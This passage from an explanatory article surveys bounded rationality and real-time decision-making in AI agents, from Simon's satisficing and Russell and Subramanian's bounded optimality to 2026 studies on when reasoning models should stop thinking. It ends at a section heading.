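# Bounded rationality and real-time decisions in artificial agents, and what they mean for AGI safety

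## What is bounded rationality, and when is a decision real-time?

Bounded rationality is decision-making judged relative to the agent's limits on information, computing power and time. The idea comes from mid-twentieth-century research on economics and organisations, and it later became important in artificial intelligence, where designers have to build machines that choose with the processors they have. A decision is real-time when the value of an action depends on when the agent takes it. The two ideas are connected because thinking takes time, and an action that would have been excellent at noon may be worthless by one o'clock.

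### Agents, utility and a changing world

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A person, a robot, and a program that reads messages and sends replies all fit this definition. Someone outside the agent, usually its designer, decides what counts as success.

Decision theory expresses success as utility, a number for how good an outcome is. An agent rarely knows which outcome will follow, so the theory uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20. If utility equals money, the gamble's expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds,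 the expected utility falls to zero, so a perfectly rational agent takes the first gamble.

This ideal does not require knowledge of the future. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was still rational, because rationality depends only on the measure of success and on what the agent has perceived, what it knows and what it can do. This list leaves out the time it takes to work out the answer. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed the gap in 1967, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

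The omission does little harm in a static environment. A crossword doesn't change while the solver thinks, and a right answer is as good after an hour as after a minute. A dynamic environment keeps changing while the agent decides, as a taxi and the traffic around it keep moving while the driver thinks. Chess with a clock lies between the two, because the position stays the same during a player's turn but the player's prospects get worse with every minute.

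### Simon's objection to the perfect maximiser

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that economics needed a different picture of the person who chooses. The "economic man" of traditional theory knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon pointed out that such a person must attach a value to every possible outcome, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. He must also rank all outcomes consistently and know what each action will lead to, or at least the odds of each result. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these computations in situations of any complexity.

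Simon proposed using a threshold instead, which psychologists call an aspiration level. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. The seller might reasonably take $16,000, even though $25,000 would be better, because offers may come one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. An appendix to the paper derives the best possible threshold for such a case. On any given day, it equals the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today and setting the best thresholds from tomorrow onwards. To calculate it, the seller needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of all later offers. A seller without that information starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers come in. More generally, aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they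 are scarce.

Simon used chess to estimate how much search a player saves by looking for a good move instead of the best one. In the middle of a game, there are roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each side. Simon took two such positions, looked for a move that led to a clearly won game, and then checked the opponent's possible replies. He had to examine fewer than a hundred lines in each position.

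Simon called this procedure satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard and then taking it. The phrase "bounded rationality" dates from 1957. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to settle for less than the optimum. A decision maker can find the exact optimum for a simplified picture of the world or a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one, and neither approach is better in general.

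Satisficing explains how an agent can choose with only modest calculation, but it is less useful for designing a machine. The rule doesn't specify how high the agent's standard should be, and an agent whose standard is too high for the time available will still be searching when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian (1995) make a related complaint in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, that Simon's work describes real decision makers well but did not lead to a general recipe for building good ones.

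### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that the designer of an intelligent machine might aim for. A chess program shows how much these properties differ. Suppose it searches every line of play to the end of the game before it moves. Under tournament rules, a player who runs out of time loses. The program's search doesn't account for this limit, and it would find the right move long after its time had run out.

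The program is not perfectly rational. A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has so far. No physical machine does this outside trivial environments, because computing which action to choose takes time.

An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. The slow chess program meets this standard, but Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and they regard its actual behaviour as absurdly far from rational. They were criticizing much of the AI research of their day, which they thought pursued this standard by designing programs that were right in principle, then speeding them up by trial and error and hoping for the best.

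A natural repair is to treat thinking as something the agent also chooses. Under metalevel rationality, the agent finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1971 as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. A chess program of this kind would examine a line of play only if the expected improvement in its move outweighed the time spent (the difference is the value of that computation), and it would move before its time ran out. But working out which computations are worthwhile is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Savage had suspected that any attempt to include the effort of thinking in the theory would end in paradox, but he could not prove it. Working chess programs use simple rules for how far to look ahead, which help a good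 deal, though nobody has proved that they are the best ones.

Bounded optimality evaluates programs rather than individual actions or computations. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program its machine can run for the class of environments it will face. For example, a personal computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the highest expected score against a given population of opponents under tournament rules. A program that searches exhaustively is not the best, because it would lose on time. The best program may well play inferior moves in some positions and still meet the standard, which applies to its results over the whole range of games.

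Of the four, only bounded optimality both accounts for time limits and is, by definition, achievable by a real machine. That is a strong argument for it as a target, but a designer can know that a best chess program exists without knowing which one it is, and the theorems that Russell and Subramanian went on to prove concern much simpler agents. The definition also assumes that the designer can specify which environments the agent will meet and how likely each one is. This assumption is reasonable for chess but much harder to meet for the agents that companies now build on language models. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes these agents as putting together courses of action for tools and settings that nobody has completely modeled in advance.

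### Computable choices and feasible ones

The chess program's failure illustrates the difference between computable and feasible choices, which people often blur when they talk about "solving" a problem. A choice is computable if some program eventually produces it. It is feasible for a particular machine if some program running on that machine produces it by the deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather that takes two days to calculate is computable but not feasible.

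Russell and Subramanian make this precise with an agent function, which specifies what the agent does at each tick of time, given everything it has perceived up to that tick. If a program is still computing at some tick, its output for that tick is a null action, or perhaps a repetition of the previous action. So even a program that is far too slow implements an agent function, though not the one its designer intended. Perfect rationality requires the best of all conceivable agent functions, whereas bounded optimality requires the best of those the machine can implement, which is a much smaller set. That set depends on the hardware, so a faster processor can make a previously infeasible choice feasible without changing what is computable.

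If an agent takes a while to deliberate, the action that follows an observation may be a response to things the agent perceived much earlier, rather than to that observation.

### Time limits, stale information and default actions

Russell and Subramanian define three ways in which time can press on a decision.

With a fixed deadline, the agent knows when its time to act runs out. Acting at any point before the deadline brings the same utility, and acting afterwards has no effect. In a competition that closes at midnight, for example, an entry sent at breakfast scores no better than one sent at 11.55 p.m. Russell and Subramanian treat the deadline as part of the utility function rather than the physical environment, because a deadline and a starter's pistol both mark a moment in time and differ only in whether the agent benefits from acting before that moment or after it.

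With a steady cost of delay, each unit of waiting reduces the value of an action by the same amount. A taxi waiting with its meter running is one example, and a consultation with a lawyer is another. If the cost is *c* per minute, the same action taken ten minutes later is worth 10*c* less. No situation is like this forever, since losses cannot grow without end, but a straight line is a useful approximation over short periods.

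In the third case, the deadline falls at an unknown moment, and the agent knows at most how probable each moment is. Sometimes a warning comes, and an agent with an answer ready can still use it. Russell and Subramanian study a machine that reads addresses on letters and drops each letter into a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable moment, and the machine jams if the current one is still in the way. Sometimes there is no warning, and the agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff", like a researcher who keeps polishing a paper while a rival may be about to publish the same result. Russell and Subramanian don't analyse this harder case.

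Delay can also make an agent's information stale, meaning that its observations stop being true while it is reasoning from them. For example, a traveller compares hotels for half an hour and settles on the best one, then finds that its last room has gone. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* mentions a fully booked hotel as a case of information that dates quickly, and adds that there is little use in taking ten minutes to work out what was the best thing to do ten minutes ago. Chess does not have this problem because the pieces stay where they are during a player's turn. A chess clock is therefore a good model of a deadline, but not of situations like traffic that change while the agent is thinking.

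The default action is what happens when the agent has not chosen an action in time. For example, a driver who cannot decide whether to take a motorway exit stays in lane and drives past it. The default has consequences even though nobody chose it, so doing nothing may be unsafe for a machine in doubt. *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a delivery robot that stops whenever it meets a person. Its momentum prevents it from stopping instantly, and if it does stop suddenly, the people behind may run into it.

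### What a rule requires of the agent

One way to keep an AI agent safe is to give it rules, whether the agent is a warehouse robot or a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. But following a rule takes computation. An agent ordered not to injure anyone has to work out which of its possible actions would injure someone, and it may have little time to do so. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use.

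Some requirements of rationality would take too long to meet at any realistic computing speed. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation for one seemingly modest requirement, that a person's beliefs be consistent. Checking only 140 logically independent beliefs means going through about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, which would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Some philosophers conclude that full consistency cannot be a duty, since "ought" implies "can". Others keep it as an ideal for real thinkers to approximate. Designers have the more practical worry that an agent will still do something when it cannot finish the check.

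Russell (2017) argues in *Defining Intelligence* that there is no answer to what an agent should do when it cannot calculate what it should do. One can only ask how to set the agent up beforehand so that it does best on average. A good average may not be enough for safety if the rare failures are irreversible. Foster notes that the agent may already have taken an irreversible step by the time a system enforces a limit in reaction to a violation, so catching violations afterwards is not enough either. A safety rule protects people only if the agent, or something monitoring it, can work out what the rule requires before the agent has to act.

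## When should an agent stop thinking and act?

An agent should keep thinking only while it expects the improvement in its choice to outweigh the harm from delay. Making that judgment is itself a reasoning task, which researchers call metareasoning. It involves deciding which computations to perform and when to stop. This is hard because the agent must estimate how useful a computation will be before performing it.

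### The value of a computation

The idea of metalevel rationality goes back to 1952, when I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from type II rationality, which accounts for them. In 1968 he applied type II rationality to chess programs.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned type II rationality into a number that a program can estimate while it runs. In its simplest form, the formula is:

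value of computation = expected utility of the best choice after computing − expected utility of the best choice now − cost of computing

The first term is an average over all the results the computation might give, since the agent doesn't yet know which one it will get.

For example, an agent might have to choose between option A, which is worth 10 for certain, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 12 or 4. B's expected worth is 8, so an agent that has to choose at once takes A. If a calculation could reveal B's true worth, the agent would switch to B half the time, when B is worth 12, and otherwise stay with A. The expected result is ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 11, an improvement of 1. If the delay lowers the result by 0.6, the calculation has a net value of 0.4 and the agent should do it. If the delay lowers the result by 1.2, the net value is −0.2 and the agent should take A immediately,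 even though there is a 50% chance that B is better.

A computation that cannot change an agent's choice has no value, even if it uses no time or other resources. If option B is certainly worth 8 and option A is equally likely to be worth 9 or 11, the agent should choose A either way. Computing A's exact value would teach the agent something, but its expected result would still be ½ × 9 + ½ × 11 = 10. More generally, if an agent's beliefs are consistent, its current estimate of an option's value equals the average of the estimates it might reach later, so uncertainty is a reason to keep thinking only if more computation might make the agent switch options.

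Horvitz and colleagues illustrate this with a medical case. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and gets no ventilator, she may suffer cardiac arrest. If doctors put her on one needlessly, weaning her off it may take a long time, during which she may catch pneumonia. The doctors should use the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold set by these risks. Computing the exact probability takes a long time, so the program calculates upper and lower bounds and gradually narrows the gap between them. On a computer of the time, the gap halved about every 36 seconds and was roughly 0.25 after 72 seconds.

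Suppose doctors should act if a probability is above 0.3, and after 72 seconds a program has calculated that it lies between 0.40 and 0.65. Further computing can't bring the probability below 0.3, so the doctors should act even though they don't know its exact value. In trials on a test network of 37 medical variables, with estimated utilities, Horvitz and colleagues found that the bounds could settle the decision well before the program had finished. The harm from delay can justify stopping even before the bounds settle the decision. Their program therefore keeps checking whether more computing has a positive value. If it does, the program computes a little longer, and otherwise it recommends an action.

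### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

The ventilator program suits an emergency because a doctor can interrupt it at any moment and still get a usable answer. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy gave such procedures their usual name, anytime algorithms, in 1988. A performance profile is a curve that shows how good the answer is after each amount of running time. In 1987, Horvitz wrote in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* that this curve should rise without sudden jumps, never fall, and eventually reach the ideal answer. But a procedure that always keeps a usable answer ready typically takes longer to finish than one that gives nothing until it is done.

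An agent can calculate the best time to stop from the profile and the value lost to delay. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) works through a profile in which the answer's value after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*kt*). The value rises from 0 towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a larger *k* makes it rise faster. If each second of delay loses *c* in value, the agent should stop when the slope of the curve has fallen to *c*, because after that each second of thinking adds less value than the delay removes. The slope at time *t* is *k*e^(−*kt*), so the best stopping time is −ln(*c*/*k*)/*k*.

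With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds. Its answer then has 60% of the value of a perfect one, and the net gain after subtracting the loss from delay is 0.23. If the loss per second of delay, *c*, doubles to 0.08, the best thinking time drops to 2.23 seconds and the net gain to 0.02. If *c* is 0.1 or more, the agent should act at once, because even the first instant of thought loses at least as much value as it adds.

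Urgency can also change which procedure the agent should use. Horvitz compares two ways of estimating a probability, one that improves quickly at first and one that starts slowly but does better in the long run. The slow starter is better when there is time to wait, and the fast starter is better when a patient's condition becomes more critical. If her blood pressure suddenly collapses, a rule worked out beforehand may be better than both because it is available almost immediately, even though it never improves. Horvitz illustrates the argument with hand-drawn performance curves rather than measured ones, but it requires only that the curves cross.

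An agent can stop thinking when the slope of this profile falls to the rate at which delay reduces the value of acting, because the slope decreases steadily. If a profile has a flat stretch followed by a late rise, an agent that looks only at the slope will stop during the flat stretch. To avoid this, it would have to compare stopping times along the whole curve.

### Thinking as a Markov decision process

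In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalized the theory to cover which computation an agent should perform next, as well as how long it should keep computing. Researchers now usually write this problem as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in steps. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which brings a reward and leads to each possible new state with a known probability.

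*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) applies this model to thinking. The states are the agent's possible beliefs, and the actions are computations, each of which changes those beliefs and has a small negative reward. The agent can also choose to stop, which ends the process and gives it the expected utility of whichever real-world action now looks best.

Russell and Wefald define the value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the loss from the time the whole sequence takes. That is the right quantity, but calculating it means considering every possible sequence of computations. As a shortcut, they also proposed valuing each computation as if it were the last one before acting.

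The shortcut works when each computation adds less value than the one before, but it fails when computations are valuable only together. Callaway and colleagues imagine an emergency manager who can run slow weather simulations before deciding which cities to evacuate ahead of a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado seriously damages costs 20. Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2, and without more information the manager should evacuate.

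Suppose the manager runs one simulation for a city. If it predicts serious damage, the case for evacuating gets stronger. If it predicts none, the estimated chance of damage falls to 5%, and staying has an expected cost of exactly 1, the same as evacuating. Neither result can improve the decision, so an agent that looks one step ahead values the simulation at zero and doesn't run it. But after two reassuring simulations, the chance of damage is about 3.3%, and the expected cost of staying is only 0.67. Under the model's assumptions, the probability that both simulations are reassuring is 85.5%, so the pair is worth about 0.29 in advance.

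The value of an action may also depend on thinking the agent has yet to do. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, gives the example of a chess player who avoids a complicated move because there would be too little time left to work out the complications.

### The regress problem and ways around it

Metareasoning takes time, so an agent that wants to spend the right amount of time on it has to reason about that too, and so on without end. This is called the regress problem. Sezener reports a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for a general class of problems, finding the best sequence of computations is harder than solving the original problem. An agent that tried to metareason perfectly could therefore do worse than one that didn't metareason at all.

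In practice, designers break the regress by using a fixed rule that takes little computation at some level. In Horvitz and Breese's stopping problem, the agent applies a formula derived in advance, and their example allows 0.01 seconds for this. They also consider an agent that can plan its calculation to make it run faster. If the agent needs a particular result as soon as possible, it should plan until one more second of planning saves only one second of calculation.

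Suppose an agent needs an answer with 90% of the full value. With the profile above and *k* = 0.1, this takes 23 seconds. If each second of planning raises *k* by 0.02, the agent should plan for 5.7 seconds and calculate for 10.7, a total of 16.4 seconds. If each second of planning raises *k* by only 0.004, the agent should skip planning, because even the first second would save less than a second of calculation.

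Compilation means working out good responses to important or common situations before they arise, and storing them. A designer can do this, or the agent can do it while idle. Horvitz and colleagues recommend compilation when estimating the value of computation in real time would cancel out the gain. Taken further, the approach leads to bounded optimality. However, stored responses take up memory and help only in situations that the designer or agent foresaw.

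An agent can also learn when to stop. Ignoring the penalty for thinking, a computation's value normally lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate: the value of acting right after it and the value of knowing everything relevant. Callaway and colleagues built a program that learns from many practice problems how to combine these estimates. In one test, the agent simulated some of its two to five options and then chose one. The learned policy earned 0.654 on average, compared with 0.660 for the best possible policy and 0.60 for the one-step shortcut. An agent that always simulated as much as it could earned only 0.20, because the penalty for thinking took away most of its reward.

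These results did not include the time spent choosing computations, so Callaway and colleagues included it in a version of the tornado problem. The manager had 24 hours to decide about 10 or 30 cities, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took one to three milliseconds. Even when they deliberately overestimated this time, the manager lost at most one simulation, and the learned policy led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities.

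The scenario is hypothetical and favours metareasoning, because choosing a simulation is much quicker than running one. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of what its own computations do, which is reasonable for a weather simulation but much less so for a paragraph of a language model's reasoning.

Crude metareasoning can still be useful. Sezener describes a popular planning method that simulates many possible futures but tends to avoid simulations likely to go badly. This is a mistake, because a bad result in a simulation does no harm and may show which real action to avoid. Hay and colleagues improved the method by changing only how it chooses the first move of each simulation, which they based on the estimated value of information.

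### When language models stop on a single question

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to think at length before they answer, now also face the decision of when to stop thinking and act. Researchers usually measure their thinking in reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while it thinks. The 2026 experiments limit or count tokens or calls to the model, but the problem doesn't change while the model thinks, as it would in a game that kept running.

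Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for the point at which the right answer first appears in a model's reasoning. They gave three small models the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. In more than half of the responses they examined, the model kept going after reaching the right answer. One response reached the answer after 500 tokens and continued for another 452.

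This measure relies on hindsight. A model that has just reached an answer has no answer key, and checking is worthwhile if it might reverse the answer. A second experiment gives better evidence of waste. Huang and colleagues used a search that keeps several partial chains of reasoning going and favours those the model assigns the highest average probability. On 100 of the problems, a model with 7 billion parameters got 92% right with responses of about 2,600 tokens, compared with 84% and about 3,400 tokens under ordinary sampling. So the model could produce shorter and better reasoning than it usually did. But the search also discards many partial chains, so the length of the final response understates the computation used.

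Longer thinking is sometimes associated with worse answers. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, that models had answered both correctly and incorrectly. For 72% of those problems, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. This may be partly because models write more when they are stuck. But if extra thinking sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the performance profile falls, which violates Horvitz's requirements for an anytime algorithm. The agent then has a reason to stop early even if there is no penalty for delay.

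One popular stopping rule is to wait until the model's answer has stayed the same for a while. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Thinking* that this rule cannot distinguish a model that has solved the problem from one that cannot solve it. An answer can stay the same because it is right, or because the model keeps making the same mistake. More thinking may not help in either case, so stopping may be sensible, but nobody should act on the answer in the second case. A stable answer may also change later, just as a performance profile may rise after a flat stretch.

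Wang and colleagues therefore use two stopping rules together. After each paragraph of reasoning, their system makes the model give a provisional answer and measures the model's confidence in it. If the confidence exceeds an upper threshold, the model stops and answers. If it falls below a lower threshold, which rises as the model uses up its tokens, the system gives up on the problem. The first rule may stop the model with a wrong answer, and the second may abandon a problem it would have solved. The user sets an acceptable rate for each error, and the system sets the thresholds accordingly, using problems with known answers.

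A threshold can do well on a small set of problems by luck, so Wang and colleagues tighten the requirement when the set is small. They tested the system with 1,011 AIME problems, using 50 to set the thresholds, and repeated the test with 40 random divisions of the problems. The error rates stayed below the chosen limits with this correction but exceeded them in many of the trials without it. The lower threshold saved the most computing when many of the problems were too hard for the model, because the model otherwise often used its whole budget on them.

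The average error rate is very likely to stay below these limits on problems like those used to set the thresholds, but this statistical guarantee doesn't apply to any particular answer. When Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on problems that needed short reasoning and tested them on problems that needed long reasoning, the lower threshold became less reliable. A change in the kind of problem an agent meets could therefore weaken the guarantee without warning.

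### Dividing a budget among several questions

When several questions share a token budget, tokens used on one are unavailable for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle this, using exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each problem was worth a set number of points, and a single token budget covered the whole exam. The model saw all the problems at the start and could skip them or return to them. Fan and colleagues wrote 50 exams of each length and varied the order and the points while keeping the questions the same. They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

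The models mostly worked through the exam in order. They spent fewer tokens on later questions, with a correlation between position and tokens of −0.17 in five-question exams and −0.48 in twenty-question exams, after allowing for difficulty. The points a question was worth made almost no difference, and their correlation with the tokens spent was at most 0.11 on average. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest.

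Answering exam questions in order would do no harm if the early ones happened to be the best to attempt. To check this, Fan and colleagues let each model try every question separately with a budget of up to 40,960 tokens, and used the results to estimate how many points each question offered per token. In one set of ten-question exams, the models did no better than chance at choosing the questions that offered the most points per token. They spent about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed to answer even with the large budget.

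On twenty-question exams with a shared budget, all seven models scored lower than when they answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget. The average loss was 5 points out of 100. Poor rationing may explain only part of this loss, because answering questions separately also prevents them from interfering with each other. On five-question exams, the shared budget gave slightly better results than the equal split.

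Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort across more questions, but it did not make them choose better. In the longest exams, the five smaller models worked on 54% of the questions with a planning instruction and 40% without one. The correlation between points and tokens fell from 0.16 to 0.08 with the instruction. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the same questions came in the opposite order. The smaller models mostly did not score lower in that order.

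### Separate controllers

A designer can also assign metareasoning to a separate program. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to supervise another model's reasoning. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller either lets the reasoner continue or prompts it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. In training, the controller received a reward when the final answer was right, and a larger one if the reasoning was also shorter than in other successful attempts. Wrong answers received no bonus for short reasoning, so the controller had no incentive to cut off difficult problems early.

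The controller shortened the reasoning of the 7-billion-parameter model it had trained with by 53% and raised its accuracy over seven tests by 4.7 percentage points. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner it had not trained with, it shortened the reasoning by 46% on four tests and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 62.3% without it. The controller's training seems to matter more than its size, since accuracy was 7.6 points lower when Wen and colleagues replaced it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model more than a hundred times larger.

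Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, studied much longer tasks, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. Their controller summarizes what the work has established so far, proposes next steps, weighs each against the remaining budget, and gives the chosen one to a worker. They compared it with an agent that has the same workers but makes each decision in a single model call, using the full history. Both agents had the same limit on model calls, and the controller's own calls counted towards it.

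At the largest budgets, the agent with the separate controller outscored the simpler agent in all twelve comparisons across three models and four tests, with an average gain of about 4 points on each test. On the program-rebuilding test with GPT-5.5, it scored 71.5%, compared with 63.7% for the simpler agent, which stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls. But more work does not help by itself. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent roughly doubled its calls when its budget tripled, and its score rose by less than 3 points.

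Huang and colleagues found that models thought for too long, whereas Dahal and colleagues found an agent that stopped too soon. Differences between the tasks explain much of this contrast. A model has little to gain from more thinking once it has found the one answer to a short mathematics problem, but it can keep improving a large program for hundreds of calls. The simpler agent also decided after each piece of work whether to continue, so it could stop without interrupting its reasoning.

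The studies also seem to reach different conclusions about whether planning helps. Fan and colleagues added a sentence of advice to the question and had the model plan and solve in a single train of thought. Wen and colleagues trained their controller on the results of its decisions, while Dahal and colleagues gave theirs separate calls, a record of the work and a running count of the budget. Dahal and colleagues used GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which Fan and colleagues tested on their exams, so these experiments can't show how much of the improvement comes from the controller and how much from stronger models. Dahal and colleagues also changed several parts of their agent at once, so it is unclear which of them matters most.

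On chess problems, Dahal and colleagues' controller did worse than the simpler agent, and the runs they looked at suggest that repeated checking had unsettled answers that were already right. A controller also uses compute, so it has to improve results enough to make up for that. Wen and colleagues' reward counts only the reasoner's tokens, so training doesn't penalize their controller for the compute its own decisions use. Dahal and colleagues count every decision, and with Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, their controller scored 56.6% on the program-rebuilding test while the simpler agent scored 62.7%. The controller scored higher only with a larger budget, so an agent with little time may do better with a simpler way of deciding what to do next.

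## What is the best program for a machine of limited speed?

The best program for a machine is the one with the highest expected utility among all the programs the machine can run, counting the effects of its delays. The choice depends on the machine, the situations it will meet and what its designer values. Russell and Subramanian turned this idea, called bounded optimality, into a mathematical theory and worked out the best programs for some very simple agents. Nobody has a general method for finding the best programs for complicated agents. Two rival theories of limited reasoning start from problems that bounded optimality handles badly.

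### Architecture, program and value

In the theory, an agent consists of an architecture and a program. The architecture, *M*, is a machine that runs the program one tick at a time. At each tick, it takes the program's memory and the latest observation and produces an updated memory and an action. The program, *l*, belongs to the finite set *L* of all programs *M* can run.

A program's value in an environment *E*, written *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), is the utility of everything that happens when the program runs there. If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, the program's value is an average weighted by the probability *p*(*E*) of each one:

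*V*(*l*, *M*) = sum over all *E* of *p*(*E*) × *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in *L* has a higher value, so it implements the best feasible agent function. The definition needs no separate penalty for computation time, because a slow program already has a low value if the world changes while it computes.

A best program must exist, but there are far too many programs to search for it directly. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian therefore studied agents that face a series of separate decisions. Each decision ends when the agent acts, and the next starts afresh, so a program that does better on the average decision does better overall.

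These agents choose actions by running ready-made rules. Each rule has a run time, *t*, and a quality, *q*, which is the expected reward from the action it recommends. A program is a sequence of rules that the agent runs in order on the same observation. When time runs out or the sequence ends, the agent takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has finished.

### Which rules should the agent run?

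With a fixed deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality rule that can finish in time. If each second of delay instead reduces the value of the answer by a constant *c*, the best program runs only the rule with the highest *q* − *ct*, where *q* is the rule's quality and *t* is its running time. Running other rules first can't help in either case, because the designer knows in advance which answer the agent will end up using.

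Russell and Subramanian use an example with three rules. The first has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. An agent with no answer when time runs out scores 0. The table gives the expected score of four programs under three kinds of time pressure.

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Delay costs 0.05 per second | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
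|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Second rule | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third rule | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| First rule, then second | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

With a deadline at 6 seconds, the second rule is best because the third takes too long. Running the first rule as a precaution would be a mistake, since the second would then finish after 7 seconds and miss the deadline. If each second of delay reduces the value by 0.05, the third rule is best, with a net value of 0.7 − 0.05 × 7 = 0.35.

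When the deadline is uncertain, a quick answer can be useful as insurance. An agent that runs the first rule and then the second has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between those times and a 30% chance of falling later, so the expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the second rule alone has a 50% chance of finishing before the deadline, so its expected score is also 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

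This tie occurs only because each rule has a quality of exactly 0.1 for every second it runs, so the benefit of having an early answer equals the harm from delaying the better one. If the first rule's quality were 0.3 instead of 0.2, running it before the second would score 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the first rule alone and 0.25 for the second. Running the first rule as insurance therefore helps when the first few seconds of computing improve the answer more than later seconds do.

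Finding the best sequence is manageable even with many rules. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always a best sequence in which neither quality nor run time ever falls from one rule to the next. With 40 rules, about a trillion sequences have increasing quality. But an algorithm can build good long sequences from good short ones, and it needs on the order of a million steps if the rules take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds. The designer can do this calculation before the agent starts work, so it takes none of the agent's time.

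### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian tested the method in a simulation of their mail-sorting machine. A real system of the time used a single neural network on a chip, but the simulated machine could use up to 40 networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to read a postcode. A network that ran for *t* seconds was right with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59% for 1 second, 83% for 2 seconds and 99% for 5 seconds.

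When a signal warned that the next letter was coming, the machine had to drop the current one immediately into the bin that matched its best answer so far. If no network had finished, the letter went into a reject bin. Starting with a short network reduced rejections, and longer networks improved accuracy when there was time to run them.

The best sequence and the best single network both performed best when letters arrived about ten seconds apart on average. At that rate, the sequence achieved about 7% more utility per second than the single network, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable, because the single network's performance fell while the sequence's stayed almost the same.

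Rules of thumb were less dependable. One was to choose the network that would finish before the next letter in half of all cases. It matched the best single network when letters arrived up to 2 seconds apart on average, but did much worse when the average gap was more than 5 seconds. Another was to choose a network that would finish in 90% of cases, which did well when letters came slowly but badly when they came quickly.

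The simulation shows that a designer can improve a machine just by choosing which computations to run and in what order. The size of the gain depends on the accuracy formula, which Russell and Subramanian assumed rather than measured. If the accuracy curve rose more slowly at first, a short network would be a less useful fallback.

### A program for any time limit

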